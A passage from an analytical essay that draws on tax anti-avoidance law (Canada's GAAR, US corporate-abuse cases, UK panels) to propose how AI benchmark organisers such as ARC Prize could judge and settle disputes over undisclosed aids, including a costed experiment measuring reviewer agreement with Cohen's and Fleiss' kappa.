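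The government responded partly by writing the conflict into the statute. MacDonald (2024), in *GAAR in 2024 and Beyond*, describes a new preamble stating that the GAAR balances protection of the tax base against taxpayers' need for certainty. The government thereby acknowledged the critics' point, but taxpayers still cannot tell from the preamble where the balance lies.

The stakes are lower in an evaluation than in a tax case, since a developer who loses under the draft rule keeps the score and changes its label. But the developer also has much less procedural protection. A taxpayer can appeal to judges who did not write the tax code and do not work for the tax authority, while on a leaderboard the same few people may write the tasks, run the tests and rule on complaints. The critics' case is therefore much stronger against penalties such as bans than against a change of label.

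### How consistently courts have decided

Outcomes under Canada's general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) look close to chance. International Tax Review's *The Canadian General Anti-Avoidance Rule* quotes the Auditor General, who reported in 2014 that the government had won 28 of the 54 cases litigated since 1988. MacDonald also puts the government's later success rate at about half, after almost 500 decisions that considered the rule.

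A 50% success rate does not prove that outcomes are random. If both sides can see who will win, they have little reason to pay for a trial, so the cases that reach court are disproportionately the doubtful ones. The same would be true of disputes on a leaderboard. A study of whether a test is predictable therefore has to include easy cases too, and preferably give the same case to several judges.

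Appeals do the latter on a small scale. International Tax Review's *Is Canada’s GAAR still an enigma after Copthorne?* describes a three-way split in the *Lipson* case and suggests that acceptable planning may be "in the eyes of the beholder". Australian judges split six to five over PepsiCo. These splits show that experienced judges can agree on the facts and still disagree about their substance, but the cases were among the hardest in the system.

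In the largest study, *Corporate Shams* (2012), Blank and Staudt concluded that US Supreme Court decisions on corporate tax abuse were much more orderly than other scholars had thought. They went through 919 tax cases that the Court had decided since 1909 and found 137 in which the government accused a company of abusing the tax law. The government won 61% of these, and some features of a case predicted the result. For example, the government was more likely to win if the company had claimed a refund, by 22 to 28 percentage points depending on the statistical model.

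Blank and Staudt offer real but modest evidence that rulings follow a pattern. By a common measure of fit, their models did only somewhat better than one that gave every case the same chance of a government win. Blank and Staudt also report that alleging both an outside party and a transaction with several steps made the government 50% more likely to win. Yet the government won 60% of those cases, almost exactly its overall rate. The 50% figure partly offsets the large penalties the model attaches to each allegation made alone, so it does not mean the combination usually helped.

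More troubling, the lack of a business purpose, which scholars and policymakers discuss constantly, had no statistically significant effect. Judges can be consistent because they all respond to something the official test does not mention. Reviewers of AI results could do the same, for instance by being harder on companies they distrust.

Judges' consistency may also depend on the kind of case. *GAAR in Action* (Hwong and Li, 2020) examined decisions from Australia, Canada and New Zealand, using a scheme that sorts tax avoidance into creating tax attributes, trading them and substituting one for another. It found modest support for the view that judges are worse at identifying avoidance in substitution cases. In evaluations, the closest parallel to substitution is a tool that does work the model might have done itself, such as a route-finder. A recording of another player's moves is more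 like trading, and much easier to judge.

Some inconsistency arises because courts frame the question differently. In *The substantive canons of tax law*, Choi observes that American anti-abuse doctrines traditionally weigh the facts of a transaction and ignore the statute, but that some judges consider the statute anyway. He proposes treating the doctrines as presumptions that the text or purpose of a statute can rebut. The draft rule avoids part of this problem by requiring every reviewer to start from the same written claim.

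### Whether reviewers of transcripts agree

People can agree well when they label what went wrong in an agent's run. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues had experts sort failures into types, and refined the definitions until the experts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An AI reviewer agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.77.

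Those reviewers were describing failures, which is easier than deciding who deserves credit for a success. Nobody seems to have measured how well reviewers agree about credit. The dispute over where ForgeCode's answers came from is discouraging, but better logs could have prevented it, so it is weak evidence about whether two people with the same complete record would agree.

### Settling questions before the run

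Tax systems have several ways to make a standard more predictable, and some of them would have helped the developer in March. One is the advance ruling. Many tax authorities will say how they would treat a planned transaction, and they stand by the answer if the taxpayer described the facts correctly. A benchmark team could give similar rulings on a harness and its list of aids. ARC Prize already asks people to consult it before they submit a system for verification, though its policy includes no promise of a binding answer.

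Rulings need limits, because an entrant could submit one variant after another to find the most help that the organisers will accept. Rulings could also reveal information about the hidden tasks, a risk that tax officials do not face. If a developer asks whether a skill file on Core War is too close to those tasks, she learns something from either answer. The organisers should therefore rule on kinds of aid and how the developer prepared them, and refuse to compare anything with the hidden tasks.

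Published examples take less work, since a team can write up each ruling after making it. A useful example includes the fact that would have changed the result. If the team writes only "We accepted a map of places the agent had visited", people can still argue about every other map. It is better to add "We would have rejected it if it had shown places the agent had not reached".

A safe harbour is a set of conditions that guarantees acceptance. For a claim about unfamiliar tasks, the conditions might be an empty memory, an unmodified public harness, and no prompt written after anyone on the team had seen the tasks. Most entrants could then qualify without a judge having to apply the standard, while anyone who wanted a more unusual harness would accept some uncertainty about the ruling.

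The conditions have to be right, because people will design their systems to meet them. For outside submissions on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize limits the gap between public and semi-private scores to 15 points in either direction, even though it expects the semi-private score to be higher. A system that scored 60% on the public games and 46% on the semi-private ones would pass, although the drop is a sign of overfitting. A limit that allowed a large rise from the public score to the semi-private score, but only a small fall, would better fit the foundation's expectation.

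### Settling disputes afterwards

Britain's high threshold for abuse, the "double reasonableness" test, would reassure developers, but it is a bad test for a label. If reasonable people disagree about whether Gemini finished a game alone, readers should not see an unqualified statement that it did. Organisers could use the high threshold for bans and removals, and base the label on whichever view has better evidence.

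A leaderboard's organizers could also send disputes to an independent panel like Britain's. Canada's equivalent is a committee of officials from the revenue agency and two government departments. By September 2013 it had recommended using the general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) in 897 of 1,163 cases. When the Auditor General tried to check its decisions for 2012, a third of them had no documentation. A leaderboard's panel should publish its reasons, because otherwise entrants will learn only who won each dispute.

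ARC Prize has a panel of three academics who review its policy and general approach but do not check every result. This is a sensible use of unpaid or lightly paid experts, who would soon quit if they had to read hundreds of transcripts for each complaint.

Reducing penalties for teams that disclose aid would burden them very little. Canada penalises undisclosed transactions and gives the authorities three extra years to reassess them. MacDonald objects that the penalty requires no fault and treats a case on which judges might disagree like a clear abuse. A leaderboard can avoid that problem by changing only the label of an entry that lists the aid, and by letting entrants who left it out by accident correct the entry without penalty before anyone complains. Organisers could remove entries whose entrants deliberately hid an aid. They could also set a deadline of, say, 90 days for challenging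 an aid, with no deadline if the entrant had hidden it.

Finally, organisers can require accusers to be specific. Canada's Tax Court has ruled that the revenue agency must tell a taxpayer how the specific provisions were abused, according to International Tax Review's *Is the disclosure ruling in Birchcliff a ray of light*. A rival who complains should likewise identify the claim, the aid and the part of the ability that the aid supplied, and point to a passage in the transcript or code. Saying that the harness looks custom-made would not be enough. This requirement is fair only if the records are public, because outsiders cannot quote from private files.

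### What a small team can afford

A team of three or four people could write a dozen examples, a safe harbour, a complaint form and a disclosure policy in a week or two. Advance rulings would take staff time throughout the year, so a small team might limit each entry to one question. A standing panel costs the most. If three reviewers each spend eight hours on a dispute at $100 an hour, it costs $2,400, close to the $2,500 that ARC Prize will reimburse for a newly verified high score. A team could pay for a few such disputes a year, but not one for every entry.

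The companies being tested may fund this work. ARC Prize accepts donations and computing credits from AI laboratories. It names its donors and says that they cannot influence or delay results. Its board members and staff must stay out of decisions about any laboratory in which they have an interest, including shares, advisory roles, and past or pending jobs.

These rules deal well with an individual's conflict of interest, but not with an organisation's dependence on its donors. A team that needs next year's donation has a reason to avoid rulings its donors would dislike, even if nobody on its staff owns shares. A standard makes such favouritism harder to detect, because an outsider cannot easily disprove a judgement like "this is a general product feature". A written list leaves less room for favouritism, although a donor might try to influence what goes on it.

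A laboratory that runs the benchmark should not rule on its own entries or its competitors'. Outside reviewers could rule instead, using files with the names removed. Suitable reviewers may be hard to find, since many people who understand these harnesses work for a laboratory or hope to.

### An experiment to measure agreement

Giving several reviewers the same 60 cases could test the objection. Each case would include the claim, the aids, a record of where the aids came from, and any scores with and without them. About half the cases could describe real runs. The rest could be copies of those with one important fact changed, for example so that a map shows unvisited places, to see whether reviewers notice. The organisers would remove the names of models and companies, and ask reviewers to say if they recognised a case anyway.

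Twelve reviewers from laboratories, benchmark teams and independent developers would be enough for a first attempt. The organisers would randomly assign six to the draft rule and six to a plain list of banned aids. Someone who prefers lists should write the list, since beating a careless one would not show that the rule is better than a good list. Each reviewer would work alone and, before any discussion, record either their answers to the draft rule's questions or the list item they relied on. AI models from several companies could judge the same files, with their results kept separate.

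The human reviewers would need 240 hours at 20 minutes a case. At $100 an hour, that would cost $24,000, which is less than ARC Prize spent on one run of GPT-6 Astra in its Standard harness.

The simplest result to report is how often two reviewers agree, but some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two reviewers reach these verdicts:

| | Reviewer B: aided | Reviewer B: unaided |
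|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: aided | 30 | 6 |
| Reviewer A: unaided | 6 | 18 |

They agree on 48 of the 60 cases, or 80%. Each of them calls 60% of the cases aided and 40% unaided. If they had assigned those verdicts at random, they would both have said "aided" 36% of the time and both "unaided" 16% of the time, for 52% agreement by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that they covered:

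κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

Kappa depends heavily on the mix of cases. If each reviewer had called 54 of the 60 cases aided, chance agreement would be 82%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of −0.11. The organisers should therefore choose cases that are likely to split fairly evenly between the two verdicts.

For six reviewers they would use Fleiss' kappa, which counts agreement among all the pairs of reviewers and then makes a similar correction. Six reviewers form 15 pairs, and if they split four to two on a case, seven of those pairs agree.

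Sixty cases give only a rough estimate. The 95% interval for the two reviewers in the table runs from about 0.37 to 0.79. More reviewers would narrow it somewhat, but a difference of 0.05 between the draft rule and the list would still be too small to interpret, while a difference of 0.3 would be hard to attribute to chance.

High agreement alone would not make either approach good. If a list banned nothing, reviewers would agree perfectly because they would all call every result unaided. Some of the altered files should therefore contain unmistakable help in an unusual form, such as an answer reworded in a skill file or a "look again" message sent only after mistakes, so that the organisers can count how many each group catches.

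They should decide in advance which results would count against the draft rule. A kappa below 0.4 would, because the reviewers would already have the full record and better logs could not fix the disagreement. So would a list that produced at least as much agreement as the rule and caught at least as many of the planted leaks, since the list would also be quicker to use. It would be equally damaging if laboratory staff regularly excused product features that independent developers counted as help, because the verdict would then depend on who sat on the panel.

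The answers to the separate questions would show what to fix. If reviewers agreed about the route and the difference but disagreed about whether the aid supplied the ability, the organisers could write a dozen worked examples and repeat the test with new reviewers and new cases.
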